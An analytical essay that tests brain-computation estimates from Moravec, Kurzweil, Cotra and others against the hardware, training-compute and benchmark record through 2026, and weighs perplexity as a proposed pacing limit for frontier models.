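In 1998, Moravec predicted that home computers would reach his brain estimate of 10^14 instructions per second before 2030. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, or about $1,800 in 2022 money. In October 2022, Nvidia launched the RTX 4090, the gaming card in Steven Byrnes's argument about general AI, at $1,599. It does 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s. Grace (2015), who checked Moravec's forecast for AI Impacts, converted his estimate to about 3×10^13 FLOP/s, because computers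 tend to do fewer FLOPs than instructions. Moravec's forecast of speed was good whether or not this conversion is used, since the card is almost three times as fast as Grace's figure and falls just short of Moravec's if each FLOP counts as one instruction.

Renting is cheap too. An H100 rents for roughly $2 to $3 an hour, so 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of its speed, costs 20 to 30 cents an hour. By Grace's figures, it cost about $10 an hour in 2015. The price has fallen 40-fold in 11 years, whereas her trend of a tenfold drop every four years would have produced a 500-fold fall.

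In 2009, Moravec estimated that a home computer ran 10^10 instructions per second and would need another 20 or 30 years to match the brain, which moved his date to between 2029 and 2039. Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown he described. His original date proved more accurate than the revised one, probably because the 2009 estimate counted only the main processor, while the largest gains came from graphics chips, which do thousands of simple operations at once.

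A strict judge could mark him down for relying on such chips. Moravec rated the chess machine Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 as a general-purpose computer. By the same standard, a gaming card's full speed counts only for work that suits the card.

The memory part of his forecast failed. He believed computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, so he estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes based on its speed. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, about a four-thousandth of that. Even at a dollar a gigabyte, the rest would cost about $100,000.

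Moravec was also wrong about who would use powerful machines for AI. He thought no one was likely to waste a computer costing tens of millions of dollars on work that any person could do, so AI would have to wait for cheap hardware. General-purpose language models were first trained on machines at least that expensive. He did foresee that big computers, perhaps with 1,000 times a robot's processing power, would do the learning and pass the results to cheaper machines. Something similar now happens with a delay. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the best models' performance reaches consumer hardware within about a year.

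Moravec expected machines to match people at everything, including movement and social skills, within about half a century of 1998, so that forecast has more than 20 years to run. But hardware has already passed his estimate of the brain's computing power without general AI following, which counts against a simple hardware theory. He said that the supercomputers of 2008 would be more than powerful enough to match a brain, and that year a machine called Roadrunner reached 10^15 FLOP/s, ten times his estimate. Grace calculated that from about 2009, hardware matching his estimate cost less than a worker paid $100 an hour.

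Grace explained that if we were sure computers had passed the brain's speed without much happening, we could rule out the idea that hardware matters overwhelmingly more than software. We aren't sure, because the brain may do much more than the 10^14 operations per second that Moravec estimated. But anyone who accepts his estimate has to accept that machines were fast enough for more than a decade before the software arrived.

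### Kurzweil's hardware and conversation dates

In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 2×10^16 calculations per second in 2023. At the RTX 4090's launch price, $1,000 bought about 5×10^13 FLOP/s that year, or 1/400 of the prediction. Counting operations at lower precision narrows the gap but doesn't close it, even with newer chips. Nvidia's Rubin chip would have to cost $200 to meet Kurzweil's target at 16 bits, or $2,500 at its highest advertised 4-bit speed, but chips of this kind cost tens of thousands of dollars.

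Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a 400-fold gap takes 15 years to close, so hardware matching Kurzweil's forecast would arrive in about 2038. His brain estimate was 200 times Moravec's, but he gave nearly the same date for reaching it because he expected progress in computing to keep accelerating.

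Kurzweil's main capability forecast, that a machine would pass for a person in conversation by 2029, has three years left and looks much better than the hardware forecast behind it, which was wrong by a factor of hundreds. Language models already pass for people in many short typed exchanges, though deceiving an expert who has hours to ask questions is harder. Kurzweil also expected the software to come from detailed study of the brain, whereas language models learned mostly from human-written text. If his 2029 forecast comes true, the reasons may have little to do with his argument.

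### Cotra's good forecast and her bad one

Cotra expected that by 2025 somebody would be able to afford a training run of about 4×10^26 FLOP. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, took about 5×10^26, according to Epoch AI. That is very close for a five-year forecast of a quantity that grows several-fold every year. Two errors partly cancelled out. She assumed a budget of $1 billion, while *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. But each dollar bought about two and a half times as much computation as she expected.

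Her date for transformative AI has fared worse. In his 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says that most current forecasts run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, against a median in the 2050s in her model. He traces the gap to effective compute, which is the computation available multiplied by the improvement in algorithms. On his account, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. The measured figure combines a 3.6-fold growth in computation with a threefold improvement in algorithms. (The two 3.6s are a coincidence, because Cotra's covered hardware and algorithms together.)

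Most of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, but the measured rate was 200%. She wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model. She set it below the rate that Hernandez and Brown had found for image classifiers, and Alexander argues that it should have been above that rate. He reasons that the classifiers were repeating an old and fairly easy task, for which researchers had already found the simple improvements, while the newest language models had much more room to improve.

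Transformative AI could still arrive in the 2050s, so the evidence counts against one of Cotra's inputs but not yet against her date. Karnofsky's defence of the model as an upper bound also still stands. If general AI arrives in 2031, a bound of 2050 will have been correct but of little help to anyone planning for the 2030s.

### Where the new date of 2030 comes from

In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI systems speeding up AI research. Alexander reports that John Crox, in a 2025 report card, reran Davidson's version with measured rates and got a forecast of about 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the model was nearly right, and that correcting only its estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought it very close.

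The underlying calculation, which appears to be *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, gives him less support than that. It updates Davidson's forecast of when AI could do all the work in the economy. Using Epoch AI's measured growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from lowering the computation required from 10^36 FLOP to 2×10^32, which alone moved the date to 2032. Both changes together moved it to late 2028. The average across several scenarios, some with slower growth, was 2030.

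(The growth rates in the update also differ from Alexander's. It compares 2.5-fold growth a year in Davidson's interactive model with a measured 12-fold. Cotra's assumptions for 2025 to 2035 work out at about 2.4-fold, so Alexander's 3.6 probably describes the early 2020s, when she expected spending to rise faster.)

The new requirement was based on existing AI systems, not brains. The update assumes that the best systems of late 2024, at about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had guessed that going from 1% of tasks to all of them would take a millionfold increase in effective compute. Starting from 2.5% and following his curve gives about 2×10^32 FLOP. According to the update, the 2.5% is hard to ground in data, and using 0.25% or 15% instead would change the forecast substantially. Its most aggressive scenario, which started from 10%,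 had AI doing all tasks by the end of 2026, and that has not happened.

A model derived from the biological anchors gives 2030 only if the compute requirement that came from biology is replaced. Davidson's own median requirement was 10^36 FLOP, which *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* calls "pretty large". With that requirement, the forecast stays in the mid-2030s even when the model uses the correct growth rates.

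### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold rate that Alexander uses is in the middle of a wide range of estimates. It comes from research by Ho and colleagues on pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, based on the models that had reached each level with the least compute so far. At the low end, Gundlach estimated 1.6-fold a year in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, with the data and the size of the model held fixed.

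Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His best guess for all training, including post-training, was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. He warned that he might give a different estimate on another day.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in training compute | Source |
|---|---|---|
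| Matching a 2012 image classifier, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown |
| Language models with data and size fixed | 1.6-fold | Gundlach |
| Language model pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | Ho and colleagues |
| All training, including post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | Epoch AI |
| Most efficient model at each level of ability, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | MIRI |

These studies disagree partly because "algorithmic progress" includes things that aren't algorithms. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, including text written by other models. An early example is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took 3% of the computation to train. The choice of whether to count the computation used to train BERT as well can change the estimated gain thirtyfold.

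Some improvements also work much better at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other known innovations added less than another factor of ten. They then compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design, at different scales. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3×10^16. Extending that trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a more than 20,000-fold advantage. Ho points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so this figure depends on the trend continuing across five orders of magnitude.

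If the best new algorithms improve results only in larger runs, forecasters can't treat computation and algorithms as separate sources of progress and multiply them. A laboratory that stopped buying chips would also lose much of its algorithmic progress. A forecast that assumes slower growth in computing but still has algorithms improving threefold a year would therefore predict general AI too early.

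Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of running a model at a fixed level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. This decline reflects both cheaper chips and better models. It also concerns the cost of using a system, so it can't be used to measure the fall in training compute.

### What a tenfold error does to the date

When effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year, an error of a factor *e* in the computation required moves the forecast by:

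years = log *e* / log *g*

A tenfold error therefore shifts the forecast by 1.8 years at Alexander's expected growth rate of 3.6 times a year, and by about one year at the measured rate of 10.7. The last column below uses a rate of 50, which is Epoch AI's latest figure for growth in training compute (fivefold a year) multiplied by Ho's best guess for algorithms and data (tenfold).

| Size of the error | At 3.6 a year | At 10.7 a year | At 50 a year |
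|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times, in the training compute required | 1.8 years | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 times, in the brain estimate behind Cotra's neural network anchors | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 times, the width of Carlsmith's range for the brain | 7.2 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 10^13 times, from Cotra's lifetime anchor to her evolution anchor | 23 | 13 | 7.7 |

The second row is higher than the first because a tenfold error in the brain estimate changes the training compute in those anchors about 60-fold. For an anchor that multiplies the brain's speed by the length of a childhood, the first row applies to the brain estimate too.

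The growth rate of training compute affects the forecast much more than whether the brain does 10^14 or 10^15 operations per second. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 FLOP, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, the one she weighted most heavily, requires 3×10^34. If training compute grew steadily at 3.6-fold a year, developers would reach that level by 2041. At 10.7-fold they would reach it by 2031, and at 50-fold by late 2026.

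This reassuring result depends on three assumptions. Growth has to continue at the same rate, although shortages of money, electricity or data could slow it. Better algorithms have to help as much with whatever general AI requires as they do on existing tests. Above all, the true requirement has to lie within the estimated range. If no amount of training by current methods can produce some necessary ability, the requirement is infinite and the formula cannot give a date.

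*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that averaging six biological anchors doesn't help if none of them has anything to do with what general AI requires. It illustrates this with a rough estimate of the number of car dealerships in the United States. If 300 million people each buy a car every five years, each sale takes two hours, and each dealership has ten salespeople working 2,000 hours a year, the country needs 6,000 dealerships. The real number is about 60,000. Errors like these usually stay manageable, because five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two will tend to partly cancel out. But that works only if every guess is about something relevant to the answer. A forecaster who doesn't know what general AI requires could be wrong by any amount.

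Alexander replies that the extreme anchors hardly mattered because the highest and lowest cancelled out. Keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would have given nearly the same date. That makes the average stable, but not necessarily accurate. The best evidence of its accuracy comes from what happened as real training runs passed the anchors one by one.

### Passing a lifetime of computation

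Cotra's lifetime anchor, before she adjusted it upwards, was 10^24 FLOP, the computation a brain performs by age 32. By a standard approximation, training a language model takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, which gives 8.6×10^23 FLOP. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which gives 2.5×10^24. Language models therefore passed the unadjusted lifetime figure around the beginning of 2022.

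For the later models in this table, the figures come from Epoch AI, which had to estimate some of them from incomplete information.

| Model | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Lifetimes at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3×10^23 | 0.3 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5×10^24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 21 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5×10^25 | 50 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | 460 |
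| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 500 |

Companies have published little about their 2026 models, but the size of their machines gives some idea of how much training compute was available. *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts the leading training systems at 7×10^18 FLOP/s in 2022, 10^20 in 2024 and 10^21 in 2026. Running for 90 days at 40% of full speed, they would do 2×10^25, 3×10^26 and 3×10^27 FLOP. The first two totals are close to the training compute of GPT-4 and Grok-3, so a run of about 3×10^27 FLOP, or 3,000 lifetimes, was probably possible in 2026, though this doesn't show that anyone has done one.

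On this estimate, training PaLM took more computation than a person's brain does by age 32, but its abilities were unlike those of a 32-year-old. It could translate, explain jokes, write short programs and solve a little over half of a set of school arithmetic problems. No earlier kind of program had done so many different things. But it stated falsehoods fluently, made mistakes in long calculations and couldn't carry out a project lasting hours. Unlike a person in a new job, who improves with experience, it learned nothing lasting from its conversations.

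Later models could handle longer tasks. In mid-2024, the testing organisation METR found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with nearly 40 lifetimes of training, performed about as well on a set of software and research tasks as a fairly good researcher given 30 minutes. By early 2026, according to Alexander, the best systems could handle tasks that take people hours. The ability to learn on the job has developed more slowly. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI systems still struggled to improve at a complex board game through experience.

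Training runs hundreds of times larger than the unadjusted lifetime figure did not produce general AI, so the figure was too low for the methods of the early 2020s. Cotra had expected this, so she raised the anchor's median to 10^28 FLOP, assuming 2020 algorithms. Comparing Grok 4 with that median requires adjusting its training compute of 5×10^26 FLOP for five years of algorithmic progress. This compute was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms if progress was threefold a year, or about 5×10^31 if it was tenfold. At either rate, Grok 4 passed the adjusted lifetime anchor without transforming the economy. At the faster rate, it also passed the short-horizon anchor of 10^31 FLOP. Alexander rules out the short-horizon anchor for a different reason, which is that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds.

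### Hardware, or data and methods

Programs with broad abilities appeared within a few years of training runs using as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime, and in the decade when Moravec expected cheap brain-scale machines. An optimist about hardware comparisons can argue that this was no accident, because abilities kept growing as developers used more computation. Alexander notes that the trends connecting the two have mostly held. The experiments on transformers strengthen the case, because they suggest that the most important new design of the period would have looked like a modest improvement on small machines, and that researchers needed large amounts of computation to get most of its benefit.

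The coincidence with the brain estimate is less impressive because the estimate is so wide. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s implies 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over a lifetime. GPT-3 had already passed the bottom of that range in 2020, and no model passed the top until Grok-3 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nearly every important event in the rise of language models happened between those points, so the range would have appeared to predict almost any of them. Nothing in the record suggests a jump in ability at 10^24 FLOP or at any other figure taken from the brain.

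The same amount of computation came to produce very different results. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, although OpenAI very likely used less computation to train it. Epoch AI attributes this to new kinds of post-training, which taught models to reason at length before answering and made it possible to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. Conversely, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals, despite having more pre-training data than any earlier model.

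*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* treats the move to longer reasoning as the kind of change that Yudkowsky had warned would upset Cotra's calculation. Epoch AI's index of model abilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Alexander doesn't think the change is large enough to count as a new paradigm. A forecaster can count it as algorithmic progress, as Ho's tenfold estimate does, but only after seeing how much it helped, which nobody could have worked out in 2020 from hardware trends or the brain.

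There is good evidence that computation was necessary for these abilities and that more of it usually helped, but very little evidence that they appear when computation reaches the brain's estimated level. Data and methods determined what a given amount of computation could do, and they changed its effectiveness by a factor of at least hundreds in five years. A forecaster who had known in 2020 how quickly training runs would grow and methods would improve could have tracked the rise in abilities from the performance of existing models, and a brain estimate would have added little useful information.

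## Using a hardware comparison with care

An estimate of the brain's computing power adds little to a forecast of general AI, but people also use hardware comparisons to judge whether machines could ever do what a brain does, what that would cost, and how many such systems could run at once. A very rough estimate is good enough for some of these questions.

### Where a rough figure is enough

A shortage of computing power is no longer a good reason to think general AI impossible, as it was in the 1990s, when no machine came near the brain's. The two largest AI data centres together, at about 2×10^21 FLOP/s, exceed even the level that Carlsmith thought unlikely to be needed. Estimates for the brain vary hugely, but that hardly matters here because the machines are above most of the range. A sceptic now has to defend a further claim, such as that nobody will ever write the software, or that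 the brain's tasks require a deep network for every neuron, which would take all the speed those two sites have.

Comparing costs is harder. An H100 performs 10^15 FLOP/s and costs $2 to $3 an hour. At that price, the arithmetic for one brain costs two to three cents an hour if the brain does 10^13 FLOP/s, and $200 to $300 an hour if it does 10^17. Whether the hardware is cheaper than a worker paid $50 an hour therefore depends on which estimate is used. Memory can also change the answer. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses takes 1,250 H100s, at $2,500 to $3,750 an hour.

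Actual AI use is a better guide to what AI work costs than the price of renting hardware. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. Renting 10^15 FLOP/s all day would cost $48 to $72. The $2,400 of AI helped a researcher who still had to do much of the work.

The number of AI systems that could run at once is the available computing power divided by the amount each system uses. For existing systems, this calculation doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the world could soon have up to nearly two billion AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) if they run on cheap models.

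A brain estimate is useful only for systems that nobody has built, and it's easy to misread the result. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for one such system, a machine with 10^21 FLOP/s could do the arithmetic for at least a million of them, given the right software. The number could be higher, because better software could need less computation per system.

### Six checks

A reader can test a comparison in six steps:

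1. Name the claim. Decide whether the writer means that the machine equals a brain, that it is fast enough for a brain's tasks, or that general AI is near.
2. Fix the concept. Write down what the brain figure measures, such as the computing that is enough for the brain's tasks by any method, or the computing needed to copy its cells.
3. State the range. Do the sum with the lowest and highest plausible brain estimates, and note the precision behind the machine's speed. If the conclusion changes from one end to the other, the comparison hasn't settled the question.
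4. Check memory and bandwidth. Find out whether the machine could hold the program and deliver its numbers to the arithmetic units in time.
5. Separate running from training. A machine that could run a system may be far too slow to produce it.
6. Set a measure of performance beside the hardware figure. Look for evidence of what software on such machines can do.

The fourth step also matters when comparing chips only with each other. Epoch AI built a separate index of how well chips run AI models, because performance can improve much more from one chip to the next than FLOP/s does.

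### A deliberately rough yardstick

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, asks how much machine thinking a civilisation's energy supply could support. The title refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the power they command. Sharma's formula is:

*C* = *f* × *P* × *η*

*P* is the civilisation's total power in watts, *f* is the share used for computing, and *η* is the number of operations per joule. For 2026, Sharma sets *η* at 10^12 FLOP per joule, below the best figures for AI chips, to allow for cooling, moving data and idle time. The world uses about 2×10^13 watts, so it could perform 2×10^25 FLOP/s if all that power went to computing. Sharma divides this by 10^16 FLOP/s per brain and gets two billion "brain-equivalents".

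The paper does well on the first three checks. Sharma calls the brain-equivalent a "deliberately rough yardstick" and says he isn't claiming that this much computing reproduces a mind. He gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17 for the brain and warns that his counts are accurate only to within a factor of ten.

He doesn't always keep to the range, though. He estimates that worldwide AI computing in 2024 totaled between 1.8×10^21 and 1.1×10^22 FLOP/s, and converts this to between 10^5 and 10^7 brains. Dividing his lower computing estimate by his own upper estimate for the brain gives 18,000 brains, less than a fifth of his minimum. With Carlsmith's lower limit of 10^13 FLOP/s for the brain, the maximum would be about a billion brains.

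Sharma also calls his counts "physical-capacity ceilings". The FLOP/s figures are ceilings for a given power and efficiency, but the brain counts aren't, since a mind might need less than 10^16 FLOP/s.

He moves from comparing hardware to comparing ability when he writes that a 20-watt brain outperforms hundreds or thousands of watts of AI hardware at the same kind of pattern recognition. He cites no test of pattern recognition. The claim follows from his assumption that the brain does 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s. If the brain does 10^13 FLOP/s, 10 watts of AI hardware would match it at the efficiency he uses for that hardware.

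Sharma's safest results are ratios in which the brain estimate cancels out, so an error in it doesn't affect them. For example, a civilisation that used 10^16 watts, roughly the sunlight that reaches a planet, could do 500 times as much computing as ours could with all the energy it uses now.

### Counting digital minds

Derek Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, relies more heavily on such a conversion. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), he concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. One of his two methods estimates demand for each use, such as virtual friends, secretaries and game characters. The other estimates the supply of AI chips, the share that might run digital minds, and how many minds that share could support, starting from 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. He expects demand to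 determine the number, because there will probably be enough computing power for most of what people want.

The second check, on the concept, causes trouble here. Shiller defines a digital mind by traits that people can observe:

- goals that stay consistent over time
- a stable personality
- the ability to deal with a complex environment
- the ability to learn and change
- general intelligence or creativity

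A system needs several of these but not all. He leaves open whether it has experiences. He can also grade systems by scoring each trait from one to three and squaring the total, so that a system with a total of 10 counts as about twice as "minded" as one with a total of 7.

This definition doesn't require a digital mind to do as much computing as a brain. A game character with a consistent personality and modest intelligence might need far less. Shiller also counts minds by the roles they play, so one model on one group of chips can count as a hundred minds if it talks to a hundred people as a hundred different friends. A company could then raise the number of minds by adding characters, without buying more chips.

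The range also affects his conclusion about supply. Suppose that 300 million digital minds run all the time. Sharma's efficiency of 10^12 FLOP per joule gives the power they would need:

| FLOP/s for each mind | Power for 300 million minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3 gigawatts | 6% of what all data centres used in 2024 |
| 10^15 | 300 gigawatts | Six times what all data centres used in 2024 |
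| 10^17 | 30,000 gigawatts | One and a half times the world's total energy use |

With a brain estimate of 10^13, Shiller is clearly right that computing won't be the limit. At 10^15 he may well be right, because chips will be more efficient by the 2030s and most digital minds won't be busy all day. For example, a virtual friend that talks for half an hour a day needs only a forty-eighth of the power in the table. At 10^17, 300 million such friends would still need more than 600 gigawatts, so computing could be a serious limit. Shiller's case is stronger if most digital minds turn out to be simple characters, but then a brain estimate is the wrong figure to start from.

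### One data centre and three brain estimates

The data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, is part of its Stargate building programme. Crusoe, the company developing the site, planned it for 1.2 gigawatts. At Sharma's efficiency, the full site would perform about 1.2×10^21 FLOP/s. Filling it with Nvidia's Rubin chips gives a similar figure. If cooling and other overheads take about a quarter of the power and each chip draws 2,300 watts, there is enough power for about 400,000 chips, with a combined top speed of 1.6×10^21 FLOP/s at 16 bits. (The site opened with older chips, and some power also goes to other parts of the computers, but errors of that size don't matter here.)

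| Assumed FLOP/s for one brain | Brains' worth of arithmetic at Abilene |
|---|---|
| 10^13 | 120 million |
| 10^15 | 1.2 million |
| 10^17 | 12,000 |

The first answer would justify saying that arithmetic is unlikely to limit how many brain-like systems the site can run, but not that the site contains the mental capacity of a large country. The estimate of 10^13 is the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and it's too low if neurons do anything complicated.

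Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's performance. If so, the site has enough computing power to run about a million systems as capable as people, provided that somebody writes the software. That number could be used to plan for what might happen if such software appeared, but it is not evidence that a million AI workers are about to arrive or that the site could replace a million employees.

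Even the third answer is well above one, which supports the limited claim that a single data centre has enough raw speed for a system that does the brain's tasks, across Carlsmith's whole plausible range. The arithmetic also supports the conclusion that it could run many such systems, although the number could be anywhere from the population of a small town to that of a large country.

Memory changes these numbers. The 400,000 Rubin chips would hold about 115 petabytes (1.15×10^17 bytes). If each brain needs one byte for each of its 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that is enough for 115 to 1,150 separate brains, far fewer than any answer in the table. If each brain stores only ten gigabytes, as Steven Byrnes guessed, there is room for 11 million. Copies of one system could also share most of their memory, just as many users share one language model today. So the site might run a million copies of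 one artificial scientist but only a few hundred scientists who had each learned different things.

Bandwidth also limits how many brain-like programs the site could run. Together the chips could read about 7.7×10^18 bytes a second. A program that fetched one byte for every spike would need 10^13 to 10^15 bytes a second, so the site would have enough bandwidth for between 7,700 and 770,000 copies, or more if copies could share what they read.

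Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article. Abilene at full speed could do that much computation in under a day. But the medium-horizon anchor in Cotra's model, 3×10^34 FLOP with the methods of 2020, would take the site about 800,000 years. Someone who knew only that Abilene had "a million brains" of computing power couldn't tell which of these training requirements was closer to the truth.

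### What task results add

These calculations would give the same results if the data centre ran better software. Results on a test called ARC-AGI-3 show how much the calculations leave out. The organisation ARC Prize built the test from small, game-like environments whose rules and goals players have to work out for themselves. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but leading AI models scored under 1%.

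In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

Hardware didn't change nearly as much in those eight months. Epoch AI finds that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is less than a doubling in eight months. Comparing a data centre with a brain would have given almost the same answer in March and November, while the best score on this test rose from almost nothing to at least 70%.

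Astra's results on the standard and adapted setups differ by 30 points, so neither percentage means much unless its setup is stated. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that a score depends on the model, its settings, the scoring method and the "harness", the code that connects the model to the test. A harness may give the model tools or present the problem in a more convenient form. The standard setup is better for comparing models, while the adapted one comes closer to showing what Astra can do with help designed for it.

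People can also mistake a high score for general ability. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand, to the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of model abilities, which combines many tests. Two Claude models did match a contractor's work on analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

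In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) described an earlier round of these tasks in October, when the leading models also averaged 65%. They suggest several reasons why models do better on ordinary tests than on real work. Test makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models for particular tests, and many tests are designed to show progress over older models rather than to compare models with people.

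Epoch AI's tasks avoid much of this, but they come from one research organisation, so they provide little evidence about work such as nursing or plumbing. An average of 82% also doesn't mean the model can do 82% of the job, because a report that gets most things right but misses the main finding may be useless to the person who asked for it.

OpenAI's records of its own research show how uneven ability can be. From March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. In a breakdown by type of work, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on test scores greatly overstate the length of the tasks AI can handle in real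 work. Naam has a good case about the level of ability, but the doubling of OpenAI's success rate in seven months is also evidence of fast progress.

Better models are harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities useful for AI research were growing quickly and becoming more difficult to measure. Tests also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, according to Timothy Lee's newsletter Understanding AI. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 seem to be approaching the maximum much faster.

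*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises the more basic problem that test scores can rank models without showing how much better one is than another. A rise from 0% to 1% on "makes scientific breakthroughs" would change the world, while a rise from 90% to 91% on a school exam would change nothing. FLOP/s does give exact ratios, but only of arithmetic speed.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

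In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that lies between hardware and test results. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that AI companies should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Log-perplexity is the average loss over the whole text, so a lower value means better predictions.

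GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test text, the company's own code. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a recent model that began producing important new mathematics scored about 0.76. The typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%. He wants companies to agree on a limit and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor their models better, then to set the next limit in the same way.

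Perplexity is clearly a better measure of progress than FLOP/s. A network with random weights would have very high perplexity however fast its chips were, and better data and training methods lower perplexity even on the same hardware. Using perplexity also doesn't require an estimate for the brain. But someone still has to find out which abilities come with which score. Pachocki says that nobody could have known beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values, so we can't use past scores to predict what a model at 0.69 will be able to do.

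He also admits that companies use different test texts, which makes their scores hard to compare, and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief made the same point about comparing companies' scores, and researchers at Google DeepMind warned that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

The most serious gap concerns what happens after a model has learned to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good result. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki that perplexity is an excellent research tool but doesn't reflect this second stage. He compared the two companies' scores with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

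| Model | Log-perplexity | Index of abilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

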